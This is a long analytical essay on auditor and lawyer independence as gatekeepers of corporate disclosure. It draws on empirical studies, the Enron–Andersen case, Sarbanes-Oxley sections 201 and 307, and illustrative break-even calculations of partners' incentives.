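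In the study, companies that paid higher non-audit fees were more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which managers can often do by adjusting a few estimates. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that comes from accounting entries rather than cash, such as a sale that the customer hasn't yet paid for. The discretionary part is what remains after researchers subtract the amount they would expect for that kind of company. The relationship was the reverse for audit fees.

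The result for audit fees bears on the defenders' reply. If all fees from a client compromised the auditor equally, higher audit fees should also have been associated with more earnings management. They were associated with less, though this may only mean that higher fees bought more thorough audits.

Some other results were less clear. *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Non-Audit Services and Earnings Quality*, a working-paper version of the study, reports no link between non-audit services and other profit targets. Investors did seem to dislike the fees, since shares in the 25 per cent of companies that paid the most for non-audit work fell 0.4 per cent on the day of filing. A more fundamental problem is that a company that is merging or growing quickly may need more consulting and also have unusual accruals, even if its auditor is strict.

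Other researchers soon challenged the finding. *Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?* (Lisic, Myers and colleagues, 2019) reviews the dispute. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found no association between non-audit services and the quality of reported earnings. DeFond and colleagues (2002) studied going-concern opinions, in which the auditor warns that a company may not survive. Managers dread these warnings, so a compromised auditor should issue fewer of them, but the study found no link between non-audit fees and how often distressed companies received one. This is good evidence that auditors would still deliver very unwelcome news, but weaker evidence about how they treat healthy clients, which have more future consulting work to offer than a company close to bankruptcy.

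Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked at restatements, which are better evidence of wrong accounts than unusual accruals are. They found more restatements at companies that had bought non-audit services of an unspecified kind. This qualifies Frankel and colleagues' conclusion, because the problem may lie in only some services. Two later studies, using data from before Sarbanes-Oxley, found better accounts at companies that paid more non-audit fees. Audit firms have long argued that consulting improves their audits by teaching them about the client.

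### Section 201 and the European cap

Congress acted in 2002 without waiting for researchers to agree. Section 201 of Sarbanes-Oxley prohibits the auditor of a listed company from selling it:

- bookkeeping
- the design or installation of financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial services
- outsourced internal auditing
- management or human resources services
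- broking, investment advice or investment banking
- legal services, or expert services unrelated to the audit
- anything else that the audit regulator bans.

Several of these bans have a reason unrelated to fees. An auditor that keeps a client's books or designs its accounting system would later be checking its own work. The company can still buy other services from its auditor, including most tax advice, if the audit committee approves them first.

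Sales of the services that worried regulators then collapsed. In Lisic and colleagues' sample, non-audit work other than tax fell from 25.9 per cent of what listed clients paid their auditors to 1.4 per cent. They used the change to test whether audits are worse at audit firms that earn more from consulting. They took the consulting share of each audit firm's American revenue from a trade magazine's yearly ranking and compared it with misstatements, which are errors in clients' accounts that a later restatement revealed. The sample covered 46,864 sets of annual accounts from 2000 to 2013.

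Before the Act, a rise of about 33 percentage points in the auditor's consulting share went with 48 per cent higher odds of a misstatement. For a company with the average 15 per cent chance of misstating its accounts, this would raise the chance to about 21 per cent. After the Act, firms' consulting shares differed less, and a correspondingly smaller rise went with a change of less than 1 per cent in the odds, which was not statistically significant. Investors also reacted less to the profits announced by clients of consulting-heavy firms before the Act, perhaps because they trusted the figures less. After the Act, this difference was no longer detectable.

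This fits the view that the harm came from selling consulting to audit clients. But the Act also introduced regular inspections of audit firms, so the ban may not explain all of the improvement.

A less noticed result supports Coffee's argument more directly. Even after the Act, companies that bought more of the permitted advisory work from their own auditors were more likely to misstate their accounts. Paterson and Valencia (2011) had found a similar link for 2003 to 2006, which was stronger for one-off audit-related services than for recurring ones. One-off work is probably the easiest for a client to offer or withhold, but it also tends to accompany mergers and other unusual events that make accounts harder to get right, so the finding doesn't settle whether Coffee is right.

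The European Union limited the amount of non-audit work as well as the type. Under its 2014 rules, an auditor's fees from a listed client for permitted non-audit work may not exceed 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If the client paid €9 million, €10 million and €11 million for its last three audits, the auditor may sell it at most €7 million of other services.

At that limit the client still has a strong private threat. With the same invented probabilities as for Enron, an auditor that refused to sign would lose an expected €2.5 million in audit fees and €6.3 million in consulting fees. But few companies are near the limit. Coffee cites a comparison of 2017 fees at companies in the S&P 1500 and about 1,700 European companies, most of which paid their auditors less than 10 per cent as much for other services as for the audit. A few American companies, which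 face no percentage cap, paid more than twice as much for other services as for the audit.

### Consulting for companies the firm does not audit

Four of the Big Five sold or spun off their consulting businesses between 2000 and 2002, while Deloitte kept its own. Three of today's Big Four later rebuilt theirs, partly by buying other firms and mostly by selling to companies they don't audit, according to *The Revival of Large Consulting Practices at the Big 4 and Audit Quality* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020). Coffee reports that non-audit work fell to as little as 40 per cent of the Big Four's revenue after Sarbanes-Oxley, but was back up to about 70 per cent by 2017.

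Coffee treats the 70 per cent as consulting, but it probably includes tax work. At the hundred largest American firms, tax work brought in between 20 and 35 per cent of revenue in most years from 2000 to 2015. Even so, by 2015 consulting had become their largest source of revenue, slightly ahead of auditing and related work.

A company that doesn't buy its audit from the firm can't use consulting to influence the audit, but Coffee's concern is about who runs the firm. If consultants bring in most of the money, they are likely to dominate its management and may regard auditing as a low-margin product that deserves little investment. Ambitious young auditors may then try to move to consulting as soon as they can. The firm's habits could change too, since consultants succeed by pleasing clients, whom auditors are supposed to doubt. Audit firms reply that consultants improve audits by acting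 as specialists on difficult questions. Consultants did about 10 per cent of the hours on PwC's audits in 2013.

Coffee calls the evidence for his concern "thin to weak", relying on a study by Lisic and colleagues. But their data end in 2013, before much of the consulting boom. After the Act, the auditors in their sample earned on average only about 20 per cent of their revenue from consulting. A firm that consultants clearly control might behave differently.

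Consulting can also reduce a company's choice of auditors, which is already small for a global bank. A firm that consults for the bank may not want to give up that more profitable work to become its auditor. Some firms have given up an audit to keep the consulting. In 2014, PwC bought the consultancy Booz, which had a consulting agreement with the food company Hillshire Brands. Hillshire then announced that PwC would no longer be its auditor.

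Both sets of rules restrict what an auditor sells to its audit clients, but a firm can stop auditing a company and then sell it as much consulting as it likes. Colorado State University's *Research sees shift in strategy among Big Four accounting consulting firms* describes an attempt to measure the temptation to do this by comparing the needs that companies mention on calls with the services that accounting firms sell. It notes that moving from a lower-margin, higher-risk audit to consulting often makes business sense for both sides. An auditor that hopes to make this move has a reason to stay on good terms with managers while it is still auditing the company. *Client Consulting Opportunities and the Reemergence of Big 4 Consulting Practices*, the underlying paper, says there has been little research on consulting for non-audit clients, probably because the data are hard to get.

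In 2018 Britain's competition regulator proposed separating the audit and consulting businesses inside each firm. They could share a name and an owner but would have separate managers, accounts and pay. This would stop consultants from setting auditors' budgets, but it wouldn't stop a company from hiring its former auditor as a consultant.

Coffee asks why the consultants don't leave, as Andersen's once did, and presumes that they benefit from the firm's famous name. If he is right, a firm could lose consulting contracts as well as audits after an audit scandal. Consulting for other companies would then add to L, the business at stake if the firm is caught, and give it more reason to refuse. But a company that hires a Big Four firm to install software may not care much about the quality of the firm's audits.

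## Partners and local offices that depend on one client

Enron paid Andersen a little over $50 million a year, about 0.6 per cent of the firm's revenue, but David Duncan, the Houston partner in charge of the audit, had no other client of comparable importance. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, cited the firm-wide share in January 2002, when he went on television to deny that Enron's fees had bought his firm's silence. He conceded that $100 million a year was a lot of money, but said Andersen was a $10 billion organisation and Enron was "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees", according to the magazine CFO.

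### What the Enron account was worth to David Duncan

Duncan joined Andersen's Houston office in the early 1980s and became lead partner on the Enron audit in 1997, before he turned 40. The Los Angeles Times article *Key Enron Auditor to Take Stand* (2002) put Enron's fees at about $1 million a week and Duncan's pay at an estimated $1 million a year. According to the newspaper's *Andersen Auditor Details Shredding of Enron Papers* (2002), he testified that he had earned about $700,000 in 2001. That year Andersen raised his stake in the partnership, which added roughly $150,000 to his annual pay, and the chief executive asked him to join an advisory council of about 20 partners.

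Some of Duncan's team went to golf tournaments and on ski trips with Enron's executives. He also helped Enron oppose an SEC plan to restrict the services that accounting firms could sell.

In 2001 Enron wanted to keep hundreds of millions of dollars of losses off its books. The losses were in two of four entities called the Raptors, and Duncan's team backed a plan to offset them with profits from the two stronger Raptors. Andersen's internal accounting-standards group told Duncan the rules required each entity to report separately, but his team ignored the advice. That autumn senior Andersen officials decided the group had been right, and Enron announced a $1 billion charge, much of it from the Raptors.

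The break-even formula used earlier, G/(G + L), shows why the partner and the firm could see the same client so differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm has 1,500 partners and one client brings in $10 million of profit a year. The lead partner receives $500,000 of that, which is half of the partner's total earnings of $1 million. If the firm approves false accounts and is caught, it loses $190 million a year of profit from its other clients, and the partners share that loss equally.

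| Who is deciding | Yearly gain from keeping the client (G) | Yearly loss on exposure (L) | Signing pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm as a whole | $10 million | $190 million | 5% |
| An ordinary partner | $6,300 | $127,000 | 5% |
| The lead partner, who bears only a share of the firm's loss | $500,000 | $127,000 | 80% |
| The lead partner, who also loses the job | $500,000 | $500,000 | 50% |

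If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, almost everyone in the firm would want the lead partner to refuse, but the lead partner would still gain by signing.

The table covers only one year, though, and exposure can end a career. Suppose the lead partner has 20 years left to work and could replace the lost client within three. Refusing costs $1.5 million, while exposure costs the other $18.5 million that the partner would have earned, so signing pays only if the chance of exposure is below 7.5 per cent. For a partner two years from retirement, that threshold is 50 per cent. Duncan was 43 when he testified. If he had expected exposure to affect him personally, he would have had nearly as much reason to refuse as the firm did.

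Andersen dismissed David Duncan, its partner on the Enron audit, in January 2002. Six years later he accepted a permanent bar on practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying its allegations. The SEC alleged in *David B. Duncan* (2008) that he had been reckless in not knowing that his audit reports for 1998 to 2000 were false. His team's papers had rated the risk in Enron's reporting "extreme" or "very significant".

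Bratton (2002), in *Enron and the Dark Side of Shareholder Value*, argues that the Houston office risked the whole partnership's reputation to protect its own income. Organisation theorists call this "subgoal pursuit", where the head of a unit puts the unit's interests above the organisation's. But Bratton also describes a meeting on 5 February 2001 at which partners from Houston and from the Chicago head office discussed Enron's most aggressive accounting. They acknowledged problems and decided to carry on, noting that the fees could reach $100 million a year. So Duncan's personal stake can't be the whole explanation, because people with much less to gain from Enron had a chance to stop him and didn't.

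### Do offices go easier on their largest clients?

If dependence on one client makes auditors lenient, offices should treat their biggest clients more leniently than their small ones. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested this on 6,747 American companies that the big firms audited in 1996. They used the letterhead of each audit report to identify which of 499 offices had done the work. On their measure, no client made up more than 0.2 per cent of a big firm's business, but the average client made up about 8 per cent of the business of the office that audited it.

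They found that auditors were, if anything, stricter with clients that were larger relative to the local office. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, a client whose share of the office was 10 percentage points higher had about 13 per cent higher odds of receiving a going-concern warning, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Relatively larger clients also had smaller discretionary accruals. The statistical evidence for this was much stronger, but a 10-point higher share went with accruals lower by only 0.4 per cent of the company's assets, against an average of 8.7 per cent.

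Reynolds and Francis conclude that auditors are more careful with big clients because failed audits of those clients bring bigger lawsuits and worse publicity. Some of the damage falls on the local office. They cite a 1990 study by Wilson and Grimlund, which found that offices responsible for audits the SEC had criticised did worse at keeping and winning clients than the same firm's other offices. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent a draft of the paper to the SEC as evidence that fee dependence did not justify its proposed limits on consulting.

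The measure understates how much an office depends on a very large client such as Enron. Companies did not yet have to publish what they paid their auditors, so Reynolds and Francis estimated each client's share from the logarithm of its sales, which shrinks large differences. Take an office with one client that has $10 billion of sales and nine that have $100 million each. The largest client accounts for 92 per cent of the office's audited sales but only about 13 per cent on the logarithmic measure, compared with 10 per cent if all ten clients were equal. Fees rise more slowly than sales, so its true share of the fees would fall between 13 and 92 per cent. The measure therefore depends mostly on how many clients an office has, and the study largely compares clients of small offices with clients of large ones.

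Later work on office size suggests the opposite. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* reports less earnings management and more going-concern warnings among clients of larger offices, even after controlling for each client's size relative to its office. This may be because larger offices have more experienced staff, but they also depend less on any one client.

Once fee data became available, Li (2009), in *Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?*, measured the share of an office's public-client fees that each distressed company paid. According to Kao, Li and Zhang, in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions?*, Li found no significant link between this share and going-concern warnings in 2001, but in 2003 companies that paid a larger share were more likely to receive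 a warning. Kao and colleagues extended the data to 2011 and found that the link more or less disappeared after 2003. They think auditors briefly became stricter because of the scrutiny they faced after Enron.

The best evidence of leniency comes from China. *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China* found that from 1995 to 2000, individual auditors were less likely to qualify the accounts of clients who mattered more to them. From 2001 to 2004, after legal changes that favoured investors, they were more likely to qualify those clients' accounts. This fits the formula if the changes made exposure more damaging to auditors, though other things changed in those years too.

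*Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner, Office, and Firm Levels* comes closest to Duncan's situation, because it measures how much of the lead partner's fees came from each client. Again, the more important clients received more going-concern warnings and had smaller accruals. *Client Influence and Auditor Independence Revisited*, which calls the earlier findings mixed, reports that auditors were more likely to resign from a risky client if it was influential in their office.

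Together, these studies make it hard to argue that getting a large share of fees from one client usually corrupts an auditor, at least where investors and regulators can punish the auditor. They provide much less evidence about the rare client that dominates an office. Going-concern warnings also show only how auditors treat companies in trouble, whereas Enron in 2000 looked like a client that would keep growing.

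### Law partners who can leave with their clients

Law firms can have the same problem in a worse form. Suppose a firm with 100 partners earns $3 million in annual profit from one client. If the partners share profits equally, each loses $30,000 a year when the client leaves. If the firm instead pays 30 per cent of that profit to the partner who brought the client in, that partner loses $900,000 and each of the others about $21,000. Firms fall between these two systems, and the closer a firm is to the second, the more a decision about an awkward opinion letter resembles Duncan's.

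Partners who can take their clients elsewhere also have power over their colleagues. American professional rules generally bar lawyers from promising not to compete with a firm they leave, so a partner who is unhappy with a colleague's objection can move to a rival and bring the clients along. The firm risks losing all the business the partner would take, which may be worth several times the fees on the disputed deal. The same partner can also leave after a scandal damages the firm. Audit partners find it harder to move clients because auditing a large company requires a big firm's staff, although some Japanese companies did follow their signing partners when Misuzu closed. Mobility can also help honest lawyers, since a partner with several loyal clients can more easily refuse one of them or leave a firm that insists on doing what the client wants.

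Partners used to have a strong reason to watch one another, because in an ordinary partnership each of them is personally liable for debts that the firm can't pay. If a court awards $200 million against a firm with $50 million of assets and insurance, the partners owe the remaining $150 million, or $1.5 million each if there are 100 of them and all can pay. In the 1990s American states let professional firms become limited liability partnerships, whose partners can still lose their investment in the firm, but people harmed by a colleague's bad work can no longer claim the other partners' houses and savings. Bratton notes that the Big Five lobbied hard for these laws.

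A negligent partner in a limited liability partnership is as exposed as one in an ordinary partnership, according to *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism*, a study of Chinese audit firms. Limited liability changes the position of the other 99 partners. In the example, a stricter internal review that cut the yearly chance of the $200 million award by one percentage point was worth $15,000 a year to each of them, on top of protecting their investment in the firm. Limited liability removes the $15,000 benefit. In some states partners also stay liable for people they directly supervise, so a partner who closely supervises a colleague's work can end up worse off than one who does not.

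How much this mattered is uncertain. Andersen was a limited liability partnership, but its partners could still lose their jobs and invested capital. Even under the old rules, a partner who spent a weekend checking a colleague's file did all the work and got a hundredth of the benefit.

### Bias and bribery

The break-even formula assumes that auditors know the accounts are false, but often they may not. In 1997 Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that auditors who depend on a client's goodwill can't be independent, however honest they try to be, because self-interest distorts their judgement without their noticing. Prentice's *Enron: A Brief Behavioral Autopsy* makes a similar case against judges who presume that a rational auditor would never risk its reputation. People who want to be fair still tend to see the outcome that benefits them as the fair one. Auditors also give too much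 weight to a client's explanation of a suspicious entry, and once they have approved an accounting treatment, evidence against it threatens their view of themselves as competent and honest.

Enron's accounts left plenty of room for this. The company valued many contracts that hardly anyone traded, so there was no market price to compare with its figures. The employees who chose the figures often earned bonuses that depended on them. An auditor who wanted to accept a figure could nearly always find a respectable reason. Bratton suspects Enron's managers may not have needed to bully the auditors, who worked in the same building and may have picked up the company's appetite for risk.

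Bias lowers an auditor's estimate of the risk of exposure. Suppose an accounting treatment has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, a 50 per cent chance of being exposed, so the real risk of exposure is 30 per cent. An auditor who believes the treatment is 95 per cent likely to be right estimates that risk at 2.5 per cent, and signs. Heavier penalties do little to change this decision, because the auditor doesn't expect to face them.

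This explanation has weaknesses. If bias grows with the fee, as Prentice says, the clients that matter most to an office should get the gentlest treatment, but most of the office studies did not find this. Prentice also lists fifteen biases, and with that many to choose from it is easy to explain almost any failure afterwards. In Duncan's case, a group of specialists had told his team plainly that the Raptors treatment broke the rules. He may have persuaded himself that they were being pedantic, but somebody who carries on after such a warning is at most partly a victim of unconscious bias.

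Some auditors are dishonest. VBS Mutual Bank, a small South African bank that KPMG audited, failed in 2018. Coffee, drawing on the official investigator's report, writes that VBS had lent the KPMG partner on its audit substantial sums at below-market rates without KPMG's knowledge. He says this "at least sounds like a bribe". If it was a bribe, KPMG carried the risk and received none of the benefit. Fee dependence doesn't describe this case well, because the partner would have had the same motive even if VBS had paid KPMG almost nothing.

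Another South African case involved more than one partner. KPMG also worked for the Gupta family, who had close ties to the government. Money from a Gupta company, Linkway Trading, paid for a family wedding, and Coffee cites leaked emails showing that KPMG's South African office had approved the 6.9 million rand cost as a business expense. Nine senior executives resigned and some clients left. Coffee doesn't think the approval could have been careless. He suggests that firms that have already lost their reputation may survive by doing whatever their clients' managers want, but he thinks such cases are a minority.

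### Changing the partner and adding a second one

Since 2002 American law has required the lead partner on a listed company's audit, and the partner who reviews the work, to hand over after five years. As with rotation of whole firms, a partner who refuses a client has less income to lose as the term runs out. If the client is worth $500,000 a year to the lead partner, the future income at risk falls from $2 million in the first year to nothing in the last. The successor also hasn't approved the earlier accounts, so has less pride invested in them.

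The five-year limit wouldn't have removed Duncan in time, because he took over in 1997 and could have stayed through the audit for 2001, the year Enron collapsed. The new partner also usually comes from the same firm and often the same office, so the office still depends on the client. If the new partner finds that the old accounts were wrong, reporting it exposes a colleague and the firm. Rotation probably does more to limit the influence of friendship and habit than the influence of fees.

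Requiring a second partner to approve the audit before the firm signs it seems the better fix, because it gives the decision to someone with ordinary incentives. In the invented firm above, the lead partner gains by signing whenever the chance of exposure is below 50 or 80 per cent, while an ordinary partner would refuse at anything above 5 per cent. The fix works only if the reviewer has ordinary incentives too. A partner who works in the same office, hopes to inherit the client, or expects the lead partner to review the partner's own audits next year has reasons to approve. Reviewers also see a file that the lead partner's team has prepared, which makes an optimistic estimate look better supported than it is.

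Andersen's standards group had the expertise, came from outside the Enron team, and gave the right answer on the Raptors, but it had no veto. A veto would have settled that dispute with little extra work, since the specialists had already done the analysis. It would help less against a dishonest partner who kept the difficult question from the group, and not at all if head office decided that the client was worth the risk, as Andersen's Chicago head office did in February 2001.

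## Why transactional lawyers are weaker reputational intermediaries than auditors

An auditor's main product is an opinion on the client's accounts. A business lawyer mostly designs transactions by choosing a legal form, negotiating terms and drafting the documents. Lawyers also certify things, but a law firm that stopped writing opinion letters would keep most of its work. Coffee distinguishes three roles for a corporate lawyer when a company sells securities. An advocate argues the client's side, a "transaction cost engineer" makes the deal cheaper and safer, and a gatekeeper has some responsibility for the accuracy of what investors read. He thinks securities lawyers do act as gatekeepers, but only to a limited extent.

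### How a lawyer can vouch for a client

*Value Creation by Business Lawyers* (Gilson 1984) introduced the idea of the business lawyer as a transaction cost engineer. *Exit Engineering* (Landy 2023) describes this as still the usual scholarly view nearly forty years later. Gilson asked how a lawyer could make a deal worth more to both sides together, after legal fees. Winning a better price for one side doesn't count, because the other side loses the same amount. But lawyers can add value by helping the two sides trust each other.

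Suppose a factory owner sells the business for $20 million and retires. The buyer relies on what the owner says about customers and debts, but the owner has no future business that a lie would damage. Gilson called this a final-period problem. The contract can reduce it by letting the buyer hold back $2 million for two years to cover any claims. If the contract also caps the owner's liability at that amount, a lie that raises the price by $5 million still leaves the owner $3 million ahead, unless the buyer can sue for fraud. A third party who expects to do many more deals can solve the rest of the problem by staking its reputation on the owner's statements. Gilson thought lawyers and accountants commonly did this, in effect "renting" out their reputations.

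He supported the claim with observations from practice. Lawyers about to deal with a stranger often asked first who the stranger's lawyer was, which suggests they treated a respected lawyer as a sign of an honest client. Buyers frequently refused to accept opinions on certain matters from the seller's in-house lawyers. An in-house lawyer may know the company's affairs better than anyone, but has no other clients to lose by vouching falsely.

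Okamoto (1995), in *Reputation and the Value of Lawyers*, treated vouching for clients as a defining part of a lawyer's work, but thought this service was losing its value except at a very few elite firms. If companies stop needing a law firm's reputation, the firm can sell only its technical skill, at a competitive price.

### The negative assurance letter

The negative assurance letter is the closest a lawyer comes to an audit opinion. Investment banks request one before they sell a company's new securities. American law makes these banks liable to buyers for important errors in the registration statement, the disclosure document the company files with the SEC. A bank can escape liability if it investigated reasonably and had no reason to believe the document was wrong. *Reasonable Investigation in a Post-Sarbanes World* (Miller and Wright, 2003) lists some of the ways banks investigate,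 such as interviewing managers and sitting in on drafting sessions. A letter from the lawyers who worked on the document is further evidence that the bank was careful.

In the letter, the lawyers state that nothing they learned in their work led them to believe that the document contains an untrue statement of an important fact or omits a fact that readers need to avoid being misled. They don't state that the document is accurate, and they normally exclude the financial statements, which they leave to the auditor. Gilson quotes very similar wording from company acquisitions, where the lawyers typically add that they have not independently investigated the facts. He concluded that such a letter gives the buyer no new information about the business, only the word of someone who watched the seller prepare the information and doesn't believe that the seller lied.

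A lawyers' letter gives buyers weaker assurance than an audit, even if the lawyers are completely honest and care about their reputation. Auditors test the records, while lawyers rely mostly on what managers tell them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of companies selling securities are hiding something serious, and that auditors would find half of these cases and lawyers a fifth. If both always refuse to sign when they find something, about 5.3 per cent of the companies with a clean audit are still hiding something, compared with 8.2 per cent of those with a clean letter from lawyers.

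Most investors never see the letter, because the lawyers address it to the banks. The opinion that lawyers file publicly in an offering concerns the validity of the securities, as *Professionalism consequences of law firm investments in clients* notes, but a valid share can still be worthless. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, investors in American railroad bonds could read the lawyers' opinions, because the underwriters had them printed on the bonds.

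### Correct opinions that mislead

A lawyer can give a correct opinion that still helps a company mislead investors. Suppose a company raises $100 million by transferring customers' loans to a separate entity, which borrows the money from investors. Its lawyers give an opinion that the transfer is a legal sale that would stand even if the company went bankrupt. The accountants can then record a sale of assets instead of a loan, and the company's balance sheet shows $100 million less debt than if it had borrowed directly. *The Limits of Lawyering* (2005), by the law professor Steven Schwarcz, explains how the accounting treatment depends on the legal opinion. Many of these deals are legitimate, but Enron used similar entities to hide debts and losses.

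In *Can Lawyers Wear Blinders?* (2005), Coffee calls Schwarcz's view of the lawyer's duty minimalist. Under this view, lawyers may deliver a legally accurate opinion even if it will mislead investors, but they must stop helping as soon as they recognise a fraud. Schwarcz thinks a wider duty could threaten the whole structured-finance industry.

Schwarcz's rule sensibly leaves accounting to accountants, who know more about it than lawyers do. But it makes the lawyer answerable for the sale and the accountant for the accounts, so neither has to judge whether the two together give an honest picture. It also gives lawyers a reason not to look closely, because they have to stop only when they recognise a fraud.

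### Loyalty and confidentiality

Louis Grumet, a lawyer who ran the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, said that an accountant's duty is to the public and a lawyer's duty is to the client. *Accountants, Attorneys, and Enron*, a law review article on the scandal, begins with his remark. Accountants must also keep clients' secrets, but if the accounts are seriously wrong, the auditor must say so in the audit report, whereas a lawyer has no comparable report.

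Outsiders also don't usually hear when a lawyer refuses. The disclosure rules for a change of auditor don't apply to law firms, which normally leave without announcing it or explaining why. Investors therefore have little chance to learn which lawyers are strict, so refusing does little for a lawyer's reputation among them.

Confidentiality has never been absolute, though. Cohen (2004), in *The SEC's Rules Governing Lawyers*, told Congress that lawyers may not help a client commit a crime or fraud, and must withdraw if continuing would mean illegally helping the client. The American Bar Association (ABA), which drafts model rules that states may adopt, used to require lawyers to disclose a client's fraud in a transaction. It dropped the requirement in 1974 and stopped permitting disclosure in 1983. Cohen attributes both changes largely to hostility among lawyers towards the SEC's attempts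 to enforce disclosure.

Most states didn't follow the ABA. By Cohen's count, 41 states let lawyers reveal confidential information to prevent a client's criminal fraud, and four of them required it. Only 18 let lawyers reveal it to repair the harm from a past fraud in which the client had used their services. California's statute is especially strict and requires a lawyer to preserve a client's secrets "at every peril", as Cal Corporate Law's *Why I Believe Professor Kim Is Asking The Wrong Question About Gatekeepers* points out.

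Large firms have had little to fear from these rules. Cohen says state disciplinary bodies lack the money and expertise to win cases against them. *Erroneous Legal Advice as a Corporate Asset*, in The Regulatory Review, adds that regulators tend to pursue small firms that can't afford a long fight.

### A good name among people who want the deal

Managers usually hire a deal lawyer to get the deal closed. Gilson noted that clients, at their most critical, see lawyers as "deal killers" who keep raising obstacles and make little effort to solve them. A lawyer who often refuses may therefore become known for it and lose business.

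Arbogast (2009), a finance professor and former treasurer of ExxonMobil's chemicals company, argues in *Commentary on Legal and Managerial "Cultures" in Corporate Representation* that the market for legal services has made this worse. He describes companies that want a technically skilled "hired gun" and keep several law firms, which compete by being accommodating. He also thinks law firms worry less than they once did about being seen as enablers of illegal deals. His evidence is a set of cases, mostly from Enron, so it can't show how common these attitudes are.

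If other clients don't mind what a law firm signed, the firm has little to lose from exposure, so a false letter can be profitable even when the firm is quite likely to be caught. A partner who can take clients to another firm may have even less to lose.

But the people on the other side of a deal may judge lawyers better than investors judge auditors, because their own lawyers have worked opposite the same firms before and know which ones cut corners. A law firm's reputation may protect a lender or a corporate buyer reasonably well but do little for someone who buys shares on the stock exchange.

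### Nobody signs for the whole company

A listed company must have an auditor, so the auditor can refuse something the company needs. *Accountants, Attorneys, and Enron* notes that no law requires the company to hire a lawyer every year or to have a lawyer review its records. If a lawyer objects, the company may be able to do without the lawyer's letter, ask another firm or change the deal.

Arbogast describes how this happened at Enron. In 1997 Andrew Fastow, later the company's chief financial officer, planned a partnership of family and friends that would buy some of Enron's wind turbines. Enron's lawyers advised that the partnership wouldn't be independent enough of Enron if he and his family took part, which ended the plan. When Enron next needed a buyer, for half of an energy venture, Fastow had his assistant Michael Kopper set up a partnership called Chewco. Kopper wasn't a corporate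 officer, so Enron didn't have to disclose his involvement, and the two men privately agreed to share the profits.

Jordan Mintz, an Enron lawyer, came in to draft a tax indemnity for Chewco and asked Kopper who its investors were. Kopper refused to tell him and said Chewco was "behind a black curtain". The lawyers stopped asking, and the deal closed on 30 December. In 2001 Andersen concluded that Chewco had never qualified for the accounting treatment Enron gave it, and Enron had to correct its accounts back to 1997.

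The earlier legal advice had stopped one deal, but Fastow had also learned from it which fact to hide. Mintz asked the right question about Chewco, but the deal did not depend on his signature. Arbogast also doubts that complaining higher up would have helped, because the lawyers would have had to appeal to Fastow or to executives who wanted the deal closed.

Dividing the work among several firms makes such concealment easier. If one firm drafts the partnership agreement, another advises on tax and a third prepares the company's filings, each can do its part correctly without learning who the investors are. Auditors also split up their work, but a single firm collects the results and signs off on the accounts as a whole.

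In-house lawyers are best placed to piece together the facts but, as Henning noted, they may lack the independence to refuse. They have also made outside firms easier to replace, which Gilson's 1990 article on the legal profession linked to lawyers' declining ability to refuse. Suppose a new firm would need $400,000 of work to learn a company's affairs. The company might accept an unwelcome answer from its old firm to avoid that cost. If its in-house lawyers already know the business and can brief a new firm for $50,000, the old firm's refusal is much less of an obstacle.

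### Section 307 and the rule on reporting up

After Enron, Congress tried to make company lawyers act on what they learn. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act told the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who practise before it on behalf of listed companies. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys*, a rule adopted in January 2003, took effect that August. It works in two steps:

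1. A lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation, such as a breach of securities law or of managers' duties to the company, reports it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive.
2. If they don't respond appropriately, the lawyer takes the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.

Before Section 307, the ABA's model rule applied only when a lawyer actually knew of wrongdoing, and many lawyers read it as making going to the board optional. Section 307 made reporting compulsory and required only evidence of a violation. Cohen strongly supported this change but feared that the SEC's version would be hard to enforce. One difficulty is its double-negative definition of evidence, which must be credible and make it unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that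 a violation is reasonably likely. A lawyer who stayed silent can defend that decision by finding a reasonable colleague who would have done the same.

The rule also allows, but doesn't require, lawyers to tell the SEC about a material violation, to prevent it or to repair the damage if the client used their services. Under the SEC's original proposal of November 2002, if the directors failed to act, an outside lawyer would in some circumstances have had to resign, notify the SEC that the resignation was for professional reasons, and disown any filing that the lawyer now believed to be misleading. Lawyers call this "noisy withdrawal", because the notice would alert the SEC without revealing the client's secrets. When the SEC adopted the rest of the rule, it said it was still considering this part and proposed an alternative in which the company would announce the resignation, but it has adopted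 neither version.

Noisy withdrawal would have made a lawyer's departure public, somewhat like an auditor's. According to Cohen, the ABA loosened its confidentiality rules in 2003 mainly to head off further SEC regulation, especially this proposal. The rule that survived may help honest directors learn of a problem before it becomes a scandal. But it gives investors nothing to rely on, so it does little to make lawyers reputational intermediaries.

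Coffee's proposals would have brought lawyers closer to that role. In 2003 he suggested that securities lawyers give limited certifications and meet standards of independence. In his 2006 book *Gatekeepers*, he proposed that an outside lawyer certify each listed company's regular SEC filings. Fox (2008), in *Gatekeeper Failures*, agrees that the filings need to be more reliable but would rather have an investment bank certify them and face limited liability if it failed to investigate properly. Investors lose most from false figures, which banks are better equipped than lawyers to question. But banks also hope for the company's future business, so they would share the auditor's main weakness.

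### Would clients stop confiding in their lawyers?

The bar's best argument against these duties is that lawyers mostly learn about wrongdoing from what clients tell them, while auditors look for it. Managers who fear that a lawyer will go over their heads may ask for less advice, and lawyers will then dissuade fewer of them from breaking the law.

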